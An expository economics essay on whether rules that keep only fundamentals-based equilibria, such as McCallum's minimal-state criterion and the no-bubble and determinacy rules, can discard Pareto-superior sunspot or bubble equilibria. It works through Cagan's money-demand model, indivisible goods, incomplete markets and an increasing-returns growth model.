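# Whether excluding non-fundamental equilibria can discard socially better outcomes

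## What a fundamentals-only rule excludes

In economics, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody has a reason to act differently, given the prices they face and what other people do. At the equilibrium price of wheat, for example, farmers want to sell exactly as much as buyers want to buy. Many models have more than one equilibrium, often because of what people expect. Someone who expects house prices to rise will pay more for a house today, and if enough buyers expect the same, prices do rise. Prices could also have fallen if enough buyers had expected them to.

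Economists generally want a model to yield one prediction. A common way to get one is to keep the equilibrium that depends only on fundamentals and drop every equilibrium that depends partly on what people happen to expect. Fundamentals are preferences, endowments (what people own at the start), technology and policy. Any rule that selects equilibria this way is a fundamentals-only rule. Such rules make a model much simpler, but they may also discard an outcome that everyone would have preferred. That possibility matters more when an actor, such as a central bank or an AI system that issues forecasts, can influence which outcome comes about.

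Woodford (1990), in *Equilibrium Models of Endogenous Fluctuations*, counts a variable as fundamental if it alters the economic relations that determine prices and quantities. A sunspot is a random signal that alters none of these relations, although people may still act on it. For example, a coin toss can be a sunspot. If everyone believes that prices go up on heads, people buy on heads, and prices may go up. In a sunspot equilibrium, what people get depends on such a signal.

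These models assume rational expectations, meaning that people forecast with the probabilities the model implies and so make no systematic mistakes. This assumption rules out expectations that events would contradict, but it still allows self-fulfilling ones.

Pareto dominance is the least controversial standard for judging whether a discarded outcome was better. One outcome Pareto dominates another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An equilibrium is not necessarily good by this standard. Farmer (2019), in *The Indeterminacy School in Macroeconomics*, points out that economies in which new generations arrive without end can have inefficient equilibria, and that a government policy may then be able to make everyone better off. The definition of fundamentals also does not ensure that the equilibrium based on them is the best one available.

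### One money stock, many price paths

The standard illustration of the problem comes from Phillip Cagan's model of the demand for money, which Cagan developed to study hyperinflation. People hold less purchasing power in cash when they expect prices to rise, because inflation eats away at it. Without its constant and its random disturbance, the model is a single line:

$$m_t - p_t = \alpha\,(E_t p_{t+1} - p_t), \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

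Here $m_t$ is the log of the money stock, $p_t$ is the log of the price level, and $E_t p_{t+1}$ is the log price level that people now expect for the next period. The left side measures the purchasing power of the money people hold, and the bracket on the right is expected inflation.

Now set $\alpha = -1$ and fix the money stock at one unit for ever, so that its logarithm is 0. The equation becomes $-p_t = -(E_t p_{t+1} - p_t)$, which rearranges to

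$$E_t p_{t+1} = 2p_t.$$

People must expect tomorrow's log price to be twice today's. If nothing random happens and the expectation comes true, $p_t = c \cdot 2^t$ is a solution for every number $c$.

With $c = 0$ the price level stays constant. Suppose instead that prices start about 1 percent above that level, so that $c = 0.01$. The public's money now buys 1 percent less, and people will hold this smaller amount of purchasing power only if they expect 1 percent inflation. Prices are therefore 2 percent above the constant level in the next period, which requires 2 percent expected inflation, and so on. After ten periods the log price is 10.24 and the price level is about 28,000 times what it would have been, even though the money supply has not changed. A negative $c$ produces a runaway deflation in the same way.

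The same equation also admits sunspots. Suppose that each period, after the log price doubles, a coin toss adds or subtracts 0.01. The average of the two possible results is still twice today's value, so everyone's forecast is right on average, even though the path of prices depends on the coin tosses.

Fischer Black argued in 1974 that holding the money stock constant does not determine inflation, because some price path fits every possible starting price. The monetary economist Bennett McCallum disagreed. In *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, McCallum (1981) noted that Black had left out the solution in which inflation is zero in every period. On all the other paths, last period's price affects this period's price only because people expect it to. McCallum called these influences "bootstrap" effects. Excluding them leaves only the zero-inflation path, $c = 0$.

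The excluded paths are runaway inflations and runaway deflations, and none of them looks like an outcome worth having. However, Cagan's equation describes how much money people hold and leaves out how well off they are, so it cannot rank the paths by Pareto dominance.

### Three versions of the rule

Woodford stated the general idea behind fundamentals-only rules as the proposition that the past and any random signal can affect today's outcome only to the extent that they change the conditions for equilibrium from today onward. If a model has just one equilibrium, the proposition follows directly. Woodford observed that economists often assume it even for models with several equilibria. They have used at least three different rules to apply it.

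**The minimal-state rule** is McCallum's criterion. It keeps the solution that uses no variable beyond those the model itself needs. A set of variables is minimal if nobody can delete one of them and still have a solution for all admissible values of the model's parameters. Counting variables is sometimes not enough to settle the matter. Suppose that the central bank in Cagan's model, still with $\alpha = -1$, makes money growth equal to $\mu$ times last period's inflation. Last period's inflation now belongs in the model, and each period's inflation is $\pi$ times the one before, where

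$$\pi^2 - 2\pi + \mu = 0, \qquad \pi = 1 \pm \sqrt{1-\mu}.$$

For $\mu = 0.75$ the two answers are 0.5 and 1.5, and both use the same single variable. McCallum chooses between them by letting $\mu$ shrink to zero. Past inflation then drops out of the central bank's policy, so it should drop out of the solution as well. The root 0.5 falls to 0 while the root 1.5 rises to 2, so the rule selects 0.5. Desgranges and Gauthier (2003) found a substantive reason for this choice in *Uniqueness of Bubble-Free Solution in Linear Rational Expectations Models*. In the one-variable models they studied, sunspot equilibria exist arbitrarily close to every other solution with the same number of lags, but never close to McCallum's.

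**The no-bubble rule** concerns assets. It keeps only outcomes in which an asset's price equals the discounted value of what the asset pays, and a bubble is any part of the price above that value. Take a bond that pays 5 a year for ever when the interest rate is 5 percent. It is worth 100. A buyer may still pay 110 without being foolish, provided the bond sells for 110.5 a year later: the payment of 5 plus the gain of 0.5 is exactly 5 percent of 110. The excess of 10 has to grow at the rate of interest indefinitely. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, write the general case as

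$$P_0 = V + B, \qquad V = q_1 D_1 + q_2 D_2 + q_3 D_3 + \cdots, \qquad B = \lim_{T\to\infty} q_T P_T,$$

where $D_t$ is the payment at date $t$, $P_t$ the price, and $q_t$ the value today of one unit of goods delivered at $t$. $V$ is the fundamental value, and $B$, today's value of the asset's price at an ever more distant date, is the bubble. An asset that never pays anything has a fundamental value of zero, so that, as *Rational Bubbles* (2024) spells out, the whole price of intrinsically worthless money is a bubble.

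**The determinacy rule** keeps an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium path stays close to it. In applied work this usually means keeping the one path that does not explode, if there is exactly one. In Cagan's model with constant money, $c = 0$ passes because it stays constant and all the other paths diverge from it. The rule's weak point is the reason for ignoring those diverging paths. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, argued that economics does not rule out explosive inflation, so discarding those paths requires an added assumption. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, objected that economists often build a model to find out whether some policy would keep the economy stable, and they cannot learn this from the model if they have already discarded every unstable solution.

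### Where the rules disagree

The choice among these rules makes no difference in many ordinary models, which is probably why authors are often vague about which one they use. But cases where it matters are not hard to construct.

If the central bank in the last example reacts violently to inflation, with $\mu = -8$, the two values of $\pi$ are $-2$ and 4. Inflation explodes under both, so the determinacy rule selects nothing. The minimal-state rule selects $-2$, under which inflation doubles in size and changes sign each period because the central bank overreacts. McCallum thought it sensible for a model to show this. The determinacy rule also selects nothing when more than one path is stable, which can happen if money demand responds more strongly to expected inflation. With $\alpha = -4$ and $\mu = 1.5$, the two values of $\pi$ are 0.5 and 0.75, so inflation dies away on every path. The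 minimal-state rule selects 0.5.

More awkwardly, the rules may give definite but different answers. In *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, McCallum (2004) showed how to build such cases by connecting two unrelated one-variable models with tiny coefficients of 0.01 or 0.02. In one model, every path with a constant growth factor explodes, and in the other, many paths are stable. The combined model has exactly one stable solution, but the minimal-state solution is a different one, with a component that grows by about 5.5 percent per period. McCallum did not claim to know which of the two would prevail.

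Stock prices supply a conflict between the minimal-state and no-bubble rules. Froot and Obstfeld (1989), in *Intrinsic Bubbles*, constructed a bubble that depends on dividends and nothing else. The price is

$$P_t = \kappa D_t + cD_t^{\lambda},$$

where $\kappa D_t$ is the discounted value of future dividends, $c$ is any positive number, and the exponent $\lambda$ makes the second term grow, on average, at the rate of interest. If the log of dividends has no trend and a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, and the interest rate is 8 percent, then $\lambda = 2$ and the bubble is proportional to the square of the dividend. No extraneous variable appears anywhere, so the solution satisfies the minimal-state rule as McCallum first stated it. It plainly fails the no-bubble rule. McCallum replied in the 1999 paper that the criterion had always meant to cover only linear solutions, and conceded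 that the original definition had failed to say so. That restores uniqueness, but it does so by a restriction on the shape of the formula, which is hard to connect with the idea of keeping out arbitrary expectations.

Hirano and Toda's own result is the strongest objection to the no-bubble rule, because they describe economies in which the rule excludes every equilibrium. In one of their examples, young workers save a fixed share of their wages by buying land from the old, so the price of land keeps pace with wages. Rents grow more slowly than wages because productivity rises faster in the industries that use mainly labour. If the price of land equalled the discounted value of its rents, it would grow only as fast as rents and become negligible relative to wages. The young would then have almost nothing to put their savings in, and the interest rate would move towards its level in an economy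 without trade in land, which in this example is below the growth rate of rents. At that interest rate, the discounted value of all future rents is infinite and no price can equal it, so the only equilibrium has a bubble. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) strengthens a related theorem of theirs for a growth model with capital, proving under weaker assumptions that an equilibrium exists and is unique.

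The land example also shows that a bubble need not be arbitrary. Technology determines wages, and wages completely determine the price of land, so people's expectations cannot settle on any other price.

### Label, hypothesis and norm

Economists put fundamentals-only rules to quite different uses, and whether a rule can cost anybody anything depends on the use.

McCallum's 1999 paper presents the minimal-state criterion primarily as a classification scheme that identifies one solution as bubble-free. A researcher who wants to study monetary policy without worrying about bubbles can then work with that solution. The classification does not predict which solution will occur, and McCallum was explicit that an economy following some other path would be no reason to reclassify the paths. The 1981 paper had already warned that the criterion has no obvious basis in individual choice and would be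 out of place in research on whether bubbles exist.

McCallum also proposed the rule as a hypothesis about markets, that actual economies generally follow the bubble-free solution. The argument offered for this in 1999 was weak. The bubble-free solution is one of two candidates when solutions are written in terms of the coefficient $\pi$, but one of infinitely many when they are written in terms of starting prices, and it is unclear which count is relevant. McCallum (2003), in *Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies in Monetary Policy Analysis*, gave a better argument, based on whether people could learn their way to the solution. In Cagan's model, for example, with $\alpha = -1$ and constant money, today's log price is half of what people expect tomorrow's to be. If they expect 0.08, they observe 0.04. If they revise their forecast to 0.04, they observe 0.02, and repeated revision takes them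 to zero. McCallum (2003), in *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable*, claims that the minimal-state solution passes a test of this kind in every well-formulated linear model. The "well-formulated" condition is important because it excludes parameter values at which a small change would make outcomes jump without limit. McCallum also accepted that learnability is more convincing as a requirement than as a guarantee.

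Evidence from actual markets is less favourable to the hypothesis. Froot and Obstfeld found that the part of United States stock prices not explained by discounted dividends moves closely with dividends, as their bubble model would predict. They acknowledged that investors could produce the same pattern if they expected the behaviour of dividends to change.

Finally, a rule can serve as a norm that binds someone whose conduct affects the outcome, such as a policymaker or a forecaster. In an example from monetary policy, *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics* (Christiano and Takahashi, 2019) studies a central bank that sets interest rates by a formula, in a model with one equilibrium near the steady state as well as others. The paper adds an escape clause, which commits the bank to depart from the formula in certain circumstances, so that the bank's own policy excludes the other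 equilibria from the economy.

McCallum's two proposals stop short of this, for a reason that appears in McCallum's response to a rival criterion. In 1977, John Taylor suggested that economists choose the solution with the smallest variance. McCallum objected that a model usually contains several variables, and the solution that minimizes the variance of one may not do so for another. A deeper objection was that low variance is a "social desideratum": no single person can bring it about or has any reason to try, so economists have no grounds for predicting that the market will arrive at it. This is a sound objection to a prediction, but it does not show that the low-variance solution is worthless. If an outcome is good for everybody and nobody has a private reason to aim for it, that is an argument for letting someone coordinate people on it, and McCallum's objection does not apply to a coordinator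 who can.

Only the norm can therefore deprive anyone of an outcome, because it forbids people to help bring about the excluded outcome when they could have done so. Calling an equilibrium a bubble does not change how likely it is. If the hypothesis that markets avoid bubbles is true, the excluded outcomes were never going to happen, and if it is false, the economist's mistake does not change what the market does. An official might trust a false hypothesis and pass up a good policy because of it, but the official would then in effect be using the hypothesis as a norm.

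Even then, the rule causes a loss only if the excluded outcome is an equilibrium, is better than the one the rule keeps, and is one that the party bound by the rule could bring about. In Cagan's model, a central bank that may announce only $c = 0$ can no longer cause a hyperinflation through its announcements, but that would have been a worse outcome.

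## Random signals in markets with indivisible goods or missing insurance

In many markets, a random signal that changes nobody's preferences, property or technology (a "sunspot") only does harm. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their consumption, and a sunspot decides whether they consume 1 unit or 3, with equal probability. Their expected utility is 1.366, the average of 1 and 1.732, whereas a sure 2 units would give them 1.414. Their average consumption is 2 units in both cases, so the sunspot only adds risk.

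The same reasoning applies to a whole economy if it is convex, which means that any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Someone who could consume 1 loaf or 3 loaves, for example, could also consume 2. Suppose that person $h$ consumes $x_h(\alpha)$ if the sunspot appears, which happens with probability $\pi$, and $x_h(\beta)$ if it does not. Now give everyone their own average in both cases:

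$$\bar{x}_h = \pi\,x_h(\alpha) + (1-\pi)\,x_h(\beta), \qquad u_h(\bar{x}_h) > \pi\,u_h(x_h(\alpha)) + (1-\pi)\,u_h(x_h(\beta)).$$

Sunspots do not change the total amount of goods, so there is enough to give everyone their average consumption across sunspot states. Every risk-averse person whose consumption depended on the sunspot would prefer this average. The averages therefore Pareto dominate the original allocation.

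In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) used this argument to prove that sunspots cannot affect what anybody gets in a convex economy of risk-averse people, provided that everyone can buy insurance against every possible event and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Under these conditions a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible allocation Pareto dominates it. An allocation that depends on sunspots is Pareto dominated, so it cannot be an equilibrium. Similarly, two risk-averse people who agree on the odds of a coin toss have no reason to bet against each other on it. If they disagree about the odds, they will bet, and the coin toss, which plays the role of the sunspot, then affects what they both get.

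The condition that everyone can buy the insurance is unrealistic because nobody can insure against events that happened before they were born. Cass and Shell showed that this restriction alone can produce sunspot equilibria, and they constructed an economy with exactly one equilibrium without sunspots and at least one with them.

The averaging argument counts against these equilibria, but less decisively than it may seem, because it compares a sunspot equilibrium with the average allocation, which may not be an equilibrium. Suppose an economy has two equilibria without sunspots, one better for farmers and the other better for weavers, and a sunspot picks between them. A fundamentals-only rule cannot produce the average of the two. It leaves people in one or the other, and the group that does worse there would have preferred the random choice.

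Cass and Shell also pointed out that people born after the sunspot never face the risk. Suppose such a person gets 1 if the sunspot appeared and 3 if it did not. The usual Pareto standard treats them as one person with an uncertain future, who would gain from a sure 2. Cass and Shell proposed a weaker standard that treats them as two different people, so a sure 2 would harm the one who was going to get 3. Every equilibrium in their model is efficient by this standard, whether or not it depends on sunspots. This removes an objection to sunspot equilibria but does not make them better than the alternatives.

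The case for exclusion is stronger where economists can describe a better outcome and a way to reach it. In *Pareto Optimal Improvements for Sunspots*, Chattopadhyay (1996) studied a simple overlapping-generations economy with one good. Its stationary sunspot equilibria, in which the signal has the same effects in every period, are all inefficient. Each has a Pareto improvement that reaches, after finitely many periods, the steady state in which money has value and nothing fluctuates. Chattopadhyay took this as a justification for stabilization policy. The result supports a rule against sunspots, but not every fundamentals-only rule. If the money is intrinsically worthless, the no-bubble rule would exclude the steady state too.

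### Two people who each own half of one good

Shell and Wright (1993), in *Indivisibilities, lotteries, and sunspot equilibria*, dropped the convexity assumption. In their simplest example, two people each own half of a single good that is useful only as a whole. A whole unit costs twice what a half share is worth, so neither can afford it and both consume nothing.

Now let them trade two claims before a fair coin toss, one that delivers the good if the coin lands heads and one that delivers it if the coin lands tails. Each person starts with half of each claim. If a whole claim costs 0.5, a person's two halves are together worth just enough to buy one. One person buys the heads claim and the other buys the tails claim, so in effect they swap halves. If having the good gives a utility of 1 and going without gives 0, each person's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.5.

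The averaging argument does not apply here, because the average allocation is half a unit each, which is useless to both of them.

Heads and tails must be equally likely for this to work. Suppose heads has a probability of 0.6. If the claims cost the same, both people want heads, but there is only one unit to deliver. If the heads claim costs more, neither person can afford it, since each can spend only the average of the two prices. Both then buy tails, and again there is only one unit for two people. No prices clear the market, so with unequal odds there is no equilibrium.

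The outcome in which both consume nothing also stops being an equilibrium when this market opens. At any prices, at least one of the claims costs no more than the average of the two, so both people can afford it, and both would prefer it to nothing. In a convex economy, by contrast, an equilibrium without sunspots always remains an equilibrium after people start to notice the signal. With a fair coin, the only equilibria here are the one described above and its mirror image, in which the two people exchange roles. A rule against sunspots would exclude both and leave no equilibrium, much as the no-bubble rule did in Hirano and Toda's land example. Enforcing the old outcome would require closing the market in claims, which would make both owners worse off.

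The example extends to larger groups. If three people each own two thirds of a unit, they have two units to share, and three equally likely states are enough. Each person gets the good in two states and goes without in the third.

When ownership is unequal, the choice of signal matters. Suppose one person owns a tenth of the good and the other owns nine tenths. With a fair coin, there is an equilibrium in which a claim to the good on heads costs 0.1 and a claim on tails costs 0.9. The small owner can afford only the heads claim, while the large owner can afford either and does equally well with tails. Each therefore gets the good half the time, even though the small owner started with only a tenth of it. This result depends on the signal being coarse. Shell and Wright also considered a continuous signal, which can produce an event of any probability. Everyone would then buy whichever states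 had low prices relative to their probabilities, so prices have to match probabilities, and each person gets the good with a probability equal to their share, here 10 and 90 percent.

Shell and Wright proved that this equilibrium is unique apart from relabelling. The choice of which events are lucky for which person is arbitrary, but ownership, a fundamental, determines everyone's chances. An economist who wants one prediction from the model therefore loses very little by admitting this kind of sunspot.

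A signal can also help when no good would go to waste without it, as another of their examples shows. Each person owns half a unit of a divisible good and half a unit of an indivisible one, and gets utility $u$ from each good separately, with $u(0) = 0$. Without a signal, half the people end up with a whole unit of the divisible good and the other half with a whole unit of the indivisible good. Everyone gets utility $u(1)$, and no allocation without randomness Pareto dominates this one. With a signal, everyone can keep half a unit of the divisible good and have an even chance of getting a whole unit of the indivisible one. If $u$ is the square root, expected utility rises from 1 to 1.207.

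### Employment by sunspot

For their main application, Shell and Wright used an economy devised by Richard Rogerson, in which everybody works full time or not at all. The people are identical and own equal shares in the firm that employs them.

The following example shows how a signal helps. Suppose that consuming $c$ gives utility $\sqrt{c}$ and that not working adds 1. If a fraction $h$ of the people work, output per person is $2.5(2h)^{0.6}$. In the equilibrium without a signal, half the people work, the wage is 3, and everyone receives a profit share of 1. Workers consume 4 and the others consume 1. Both groups have utility 2, so nobody wants to switch between working and not working.

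But the people who do not work would value extra consumption much more than the workers do. If everyone consumed the average of 2.5 and a coin toss decided who works, expected utility would be $\sqrt{2.5} + 0.5$, or about 2.08. In the best arrangement of this kind, about 46 percent of people work, and expected utility is very slightly higher.

Shell and Wright proved that markets can support the best arrangement as a sunspot equilibrium. People sell their labour in some states and use the proceeds to buy consumption in all of them, so they are insured whether or not they end up working. If the best employment rate is a third, three equally likely states are enough, with a different third of the population working in each.

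The signal brings no gain if preferences treat leisure simply as a substitute for consumption, because workers and non-workers value an extra unit of consumption equally even without a signal, so there is nothing to insure. With other preferences, the signal typically makes everyone better off in expectation, as long as the best arrangement does not have everyone working.

### Whether an explicit lottery does the same job

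The two half-owners may not need a sunspot, because they could hold a lottery. Economists model lotteries separately, with people buying probabilities directly, such as "a car with probability one third", instead of claims such as "a car if state 3 occurs".

*Comparing Sunspot Equilibrium and Lottery Equilibrium Allocations* (Garratt, Keister and Shell, 2004) compares the two kinds of market when both use the same roulette wheel with a finite number of slots. Every allocation that can arise in the lottery market can also arise in the sunspot market. The converse is true for almost all wheels, and the exceptions come from differences in pricing. In the lottery market, a half chance of a car has a single price. In the sunspot market, a claim on one slot with probability one half may cost more or less than claims on two slots with probability one quarter each, and a few equilibria depend on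 that difference. These exceptions disappear if the wheel can produce any probability, according to *Introduction to Sunspots and Lotteries* (Prescott and Shell, 2002).

So a lottery can achieve nearly everything that a sunspot can, but in a small group someone has to coordinate it. If the two half-owners each toss their own coin, there is a one-in-four chance that both win and a one-in-four chance that neither does. With 100 people and 50 units, separate coin tosses produce more than 50 winners about 46 percent of the time. In a very large population the excess is a negligible share of the total, which is why the early lottery models assumed a large population. Garratt and colleagues had to add firms that issue the tickets and match them to the goods available. With a public signal, winners are matched to goods automatically, because the market for each state's claims has to clear.

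The lottery reply is still a good one, and it limits what Shell and Wright's examples show against fundamentals-only rules. A lottery draw doesn't change fundamentals either, so a rule that excludes every outcome that depends on an event of this kind also excludes lotteries. The half-owners would lose everything they stood to gain under that rule, but almost nothing under one that exempted lotteries people knowingly enter.

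It is also uncertain how often randomness is useful. In *Lotteries, Sunspots, and Incentive Constraints*, Kehoe, Levine and Prescott (2002) studied insurance when only the household knows whether it has had bad luck. The contract must then give lucky households no reason to pretend to be unlucky. The contracts that meet this condition do not form a convex set, so random payments might help. But they proved that nobody uses random payments in equilibrium if all goods are divisible and, as is commonly assumed, people mind a given gamble less as they get richer. Randomness could then be useful mainly for goods that people cannot split, and the owners of a lasting good such as a holiday cottage can take turns instead. Production can have a similar feature if bunching work together raises output.

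### When insurance is missing

Sunspots can also affect welfare in a convex economy if people cannot insure against them. Many contracts promise a fixed sum of money, so a sunspot that moves the price level changes how many goods that sum will buy.

Kajii (2006), in *Welfare Gains and Losses in Sunspot Equilibria*, studied an economy with two periods, one consumption good and a single bond that pays a fixed amount of money. In a simple case, a saver owns one unit of the good today and nothing tomorrow, a borrower owns nothing today and one unit tomorrow, and both have logarithmic utility. Without sunspots, the saver lends half a unit and gets half a unit back, so both consume 0.5 in each period. In another equilibrium, a coin toss moves tomorrow's price level. Both still consume 0.5 today, but tomorrow's consumption changes as follows.

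| | Without sunspots | Heads | Tails | Sure amount worth as much as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.447 |
| Borrower | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.516 |

The borrower gains from the coin toss despite being risk-averse. Because the repayment is uncertain, the borrower will take on the same loan only if the average repayment is smaller. Here it falls from 1 to 0.933 per unit lent, which more than makes up for the risk. The saver bears risk and also earns less.

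Kajii showed that the effect of a small sunspot on any household is the sum of two parts. The added risk harms everyone. The change in the average return helps either savers or borrowers and harms the other group, so a small sunspot cannot benefit both. No sunspot equilibrium in this economy can Pareto dominate the equilibrium without sunspots, because that equilibrium is already efficient.

An equilibrium without sunspots is not efficient if people also lack insurance against real risks, such as a bad harvest. Everyone could then gain, and changes in asset returns and prices may shift income towards people in the circumstances where they need it most. Pietra (1993), in *Sunspot Equilibria and Efficiency in Economies with Incomplete Financial Markets*, constructed an economy in which some sunspot equilibria are better for everyone than some of the equilibria without sunspots, and no equilibrium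 without sunspots Pareto dominates them. A fundamentals-only rule could therefore discard an outcome that is better for everyone, depending on which of the remaining equilibria came about.

Pietra (2004), in *Sunspots, indeterminacy and Pareto inefficiency in economies with incomplete markets*, went further and proved a general theorem for economies with two periods. Its conditions are:

- Insurance markets are incomplete even without sunspots.
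- Assets are nominal, so they pay fixed amounts of money.
- There are enough different commodities.
- There are more than two agents, but fewer than the number of possible states tomorrow minus one.

In all but exceptional economies of this kind, every equilibrium without sunspots has some sunspot equilibria that Pareto dominate it. With 12 possible states tomorrow, for example, the theorem applies to economies with 3 to 10 agents if there are enough commodities. Pietra also proved a version for assets that pay in goods. This version requires more commodities and assumes that sunspot equilibria exist.

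The number of agents is limited because raising everyone's utility at once requires a free variable for each agent. Salto and Pietra (2011) explained this in *Welfare and excess volatility of exchange rates*, using a model of two countries whose currencies are perfect substitutes. Fundamentals do not determine the exchange rate in this model, so each additional sunspot state adds another exchange rate that can take many values. If there are not too many agents, making these rates more volatile while keeping the same average can make everyone better off.

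From the same equilibrium, they can also become more volatile in a way that makes everyone worse off. One therefore cannot judge whether a sunspot equilibrium is good or bad from its volatility. Steering people to a good one would require knowing a lot about their preferences and endowments, and a mistake could harm all of them. The proof is also local. It establishes that an improvement exists near the starting point, but that improvement may be very small.

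Some of these gains do not require a sunspot. Salto and Pietra noted that a similar result holds when exchange rates vary only with fundamentals, provided there are at least two more fundamental states than agents. With ten such states, the limit is eight agents. Adding sunspots raises it to 38 if there are five commodities. A rule against sunspots therefore still permits an improvement in economies with few enough agents, as long as someone can steer people towards the right remaining equilibrium.

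Because consumption in these economies is convex, the averaging argument still applies, and a planner who could hand out goods directly would do better than any sunspot equilibrium. Sunspots are worth considering only for someone who can influence what people expect but cannot provide the missing insurance, which describes a forecaster better than a government.

### Ranking sunspot equilibria by their volatility

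Pareto dominance often cannot rank the outcomes. Kang noted in *Price-level volatility and welfare in incomplete markets with sunspots* (2015) that some economies have many sunspot equilibria that cannot be Pareto-ranked. In *The Welfare Cost of Excess Volatility in Incomplete Markets with Sunspots* (2017), Kang stated more generally that the Pareto criterion cannot rank sunspot equilibria with different amounts of price-level volatility. The saver and the borrower show why, since a rule that removed their coin toss would help one and hurt the other.

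Kang's 2017 paper calculates the compensation, in extra goods today, that each person would need for a more volatile equilibrium to be as good for them as a less volatile one. For small changes, the total always rises with volatility, although the amount for a particular person may fall. The 2015 paper also supports lower volatility, using taxes and transfers that balance. These results are a reasonable argument for stability if the people who gain from it actually compensate the others. If they don't, the borrower loses, and whether that is acceptable is a judgement about fairness.

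Where the underlying problem is a lack of insurance, supplying it may be better than suppressing the signal. *Trading on Sunspots* (Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov, 2014) starts from a model with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and lets people trade assets whose payments depend on a sunspot. This trade raised welfare by eliminating equilibria in which disaster was likely, without any authority having to forbid people from paying attention to the signal.

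Suppressing sunspots can make an economy less efficient. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) describes Smith's analysis of a government that keeps the price level on a target path by standing ready to exchange money for interest-bearing assets. The policy stops sunspots from having any effect, but it substantially reduces efficiency. Other ways of targeting the price level leave some sunspot effects in place but reduce efficiency less.

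## Increasing returns and sunspots that raise or lower welfare

Sunspots can also make people better off when production has increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. The averaging argument then fails, because giving everyone their average working hours would reduce total output. Christiano and Harrison (1998) calculated how much sunspots help or hurt in a growth model with increasing returns in *Chaos, Sunspots and Automatic Stabilizers*.

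### Output that rises with the square of hours

In their model, a firm's output $Y$ depends on its own capital $K$ and hours of labour $N$, and also on the average output $y$ of all firms:

$$Y = y^{2/3}K^{1/3}N^{2/3}.$$

A firm that doubles its own capital and hours simply doubles its output. But firms also gain from one another's activity. If they all behave alike, with capital $k$ and hours $n$ each, then $Y = y$ and the equation reduces to

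$$y = k\,n^2.$$

If only one firm doubles its hours, its output rises by 59 percent, but if every firm does, output quadruples. Firms don't take into account what they add to each other's output, so wages and the return on capital reflect only a third of what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to total output.

Each quarter, identical households get utility $\log c + 2\log(1-n)$, where $c$ is consumption and $n$ is the share of their time they spend working. The wage is $\tfrac{2}{3}kn$, so it rises when everybody works more. If people expect high wages and work long hours, wages turn out to be high.

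Employment can stay constant at either 31 percent or 2 percent of people's time. The economy grows by 0.4 percent a quarter at the higher level, while the capital stock shrinks by 2.7 percent a quarter at the lower one. "Constant employment" below means the 31 percent level.

Fluctuations have two opposing effects on households. Suppose capital is fixed at one unit and everyone works 30 percent of the time, which yields 0.09 units of output a quarter. If everyone alternates between 20 and 40 percent instead, output alternates between 0.04 and 0.16, an average of 0.10. Christiano and Harrison call this gain from concentrated work the bunching effect. The concavity effect is the harm that uneven consumption and leisure do to risk-averse people. If households have to consume output as they produce it, they would rather have a steady 0.08 than swing between 0.04 and 0.16, so they are worse off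 alternating than working steadily. If they can store output and consume 0.10 every quarter, the extra consumption is worth about five times what they lose from uneven leisure. Households in the full model are between these two cases, because they can save by building up capital.

### What the simulations found

Christiano and Harrison compared constant employment with three sunspot equilibria. In the mild one, a coin toss each quarter moves employment up or down enough to make output about as volatile as in the United States. In the volatile one, the shocks are about nine times as large. In the regime-switching equilibrium, the sunspot occasionally makes employment jump. People work nearly all the time for a short while, then employment collapses to below 3 percent and recovers slowly.

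They simulated 1,000 histories of each sunspot equilibrium and averaged the discounted utility. Because the histories are a random sample, the averages have standard errors, known as Monte Carlo errors.

| Equilibrium | Discounted utility (standard error) | Consumption equivalent, as published | Consumption equivalent, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant employment | −378.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild sunspot | −378.21 (0.24) | +0.9% | +0.2% |
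| Volatile sunspot | −363.35 (2.14) | +11.2% | +11.8% |
| Regime switching | −570.58 (1.77) | −289% | −76% |

The consumption equivalent is the permanent percentage change in consumption that would make constant employment exactly as good as the equilibrium in question. With logarithmic utility, raising consumption by a fraction $g$ in every quarter adds $\log(1+g)/(1-\beta)$ to discounted utility, where $\beta = 1.03^{-1/4}$ is the weight on the next quarter. If $v$ is the utility of constant employment and $\tilde v$ that of the other equilibrium,

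$$g = e^{(1-\beta)(\tilde v - v)} - 1.$$

Christiano and Harrison give the same formula, but their published percentages do not follow from it. The −289 percent cannot be a fall in consumption, because consumption cannot fall by more than 100 percent. It probably describes the opposite change, since households in the regime-switching equilibrium would need about 311 percent more consumption to be as well off as under constant employment.

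The estimated gain from the mild sunspot is 0.28 units of utility, only slightly more than one standard error, which is too small to count as evidence that the sunspot raises welfare. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.1 percent of consumption to a gain of 0.6 percent. At most, the simulation suggests that fluctuations of this size do little harm in this model.

The gain from the volatile sunspot is about seven times its standard error, so chance does not explain it. Since the households are identical, each has higher expected utility than under constant employment. A rule that excluded sunspots and left the economy at constant employment would lower each household's welfare by the equivalent of about a tenth of its consumption.

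However, regime switching also makes the economy more volatile, with disastrous results. Whether volatility helps depends on how it arises, much as in Salto and Pietra's exchange-rate model.

The model also describes actual economies poorly. In an earlier version under the same title, Christiano and Harrison (1996) compared it with quarterly United States data from 1955 to 1984. Output per unit of capital rose with hours worked, but much less steeply than the square of hours, so they rejected such strong increasing returns. They also found no sign of regime switching. The volatile sunspot still proves that a sunspot can make everyone better off under increasing returns, but the 12 percent is not an estimate for any real country.

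### What a fundamentals-only rule would leave

Excluding sunspots does not by itself put the economy at constant employment. Many other paths without sunspots converge to that level, so the determinacy rule rejects it. The rule keeps the other constant level, at which people work 2 percent of the time, because nearby paths move away from it. Discounted utility there is about −1,170, far below even that of the regime-switching equilibrium.

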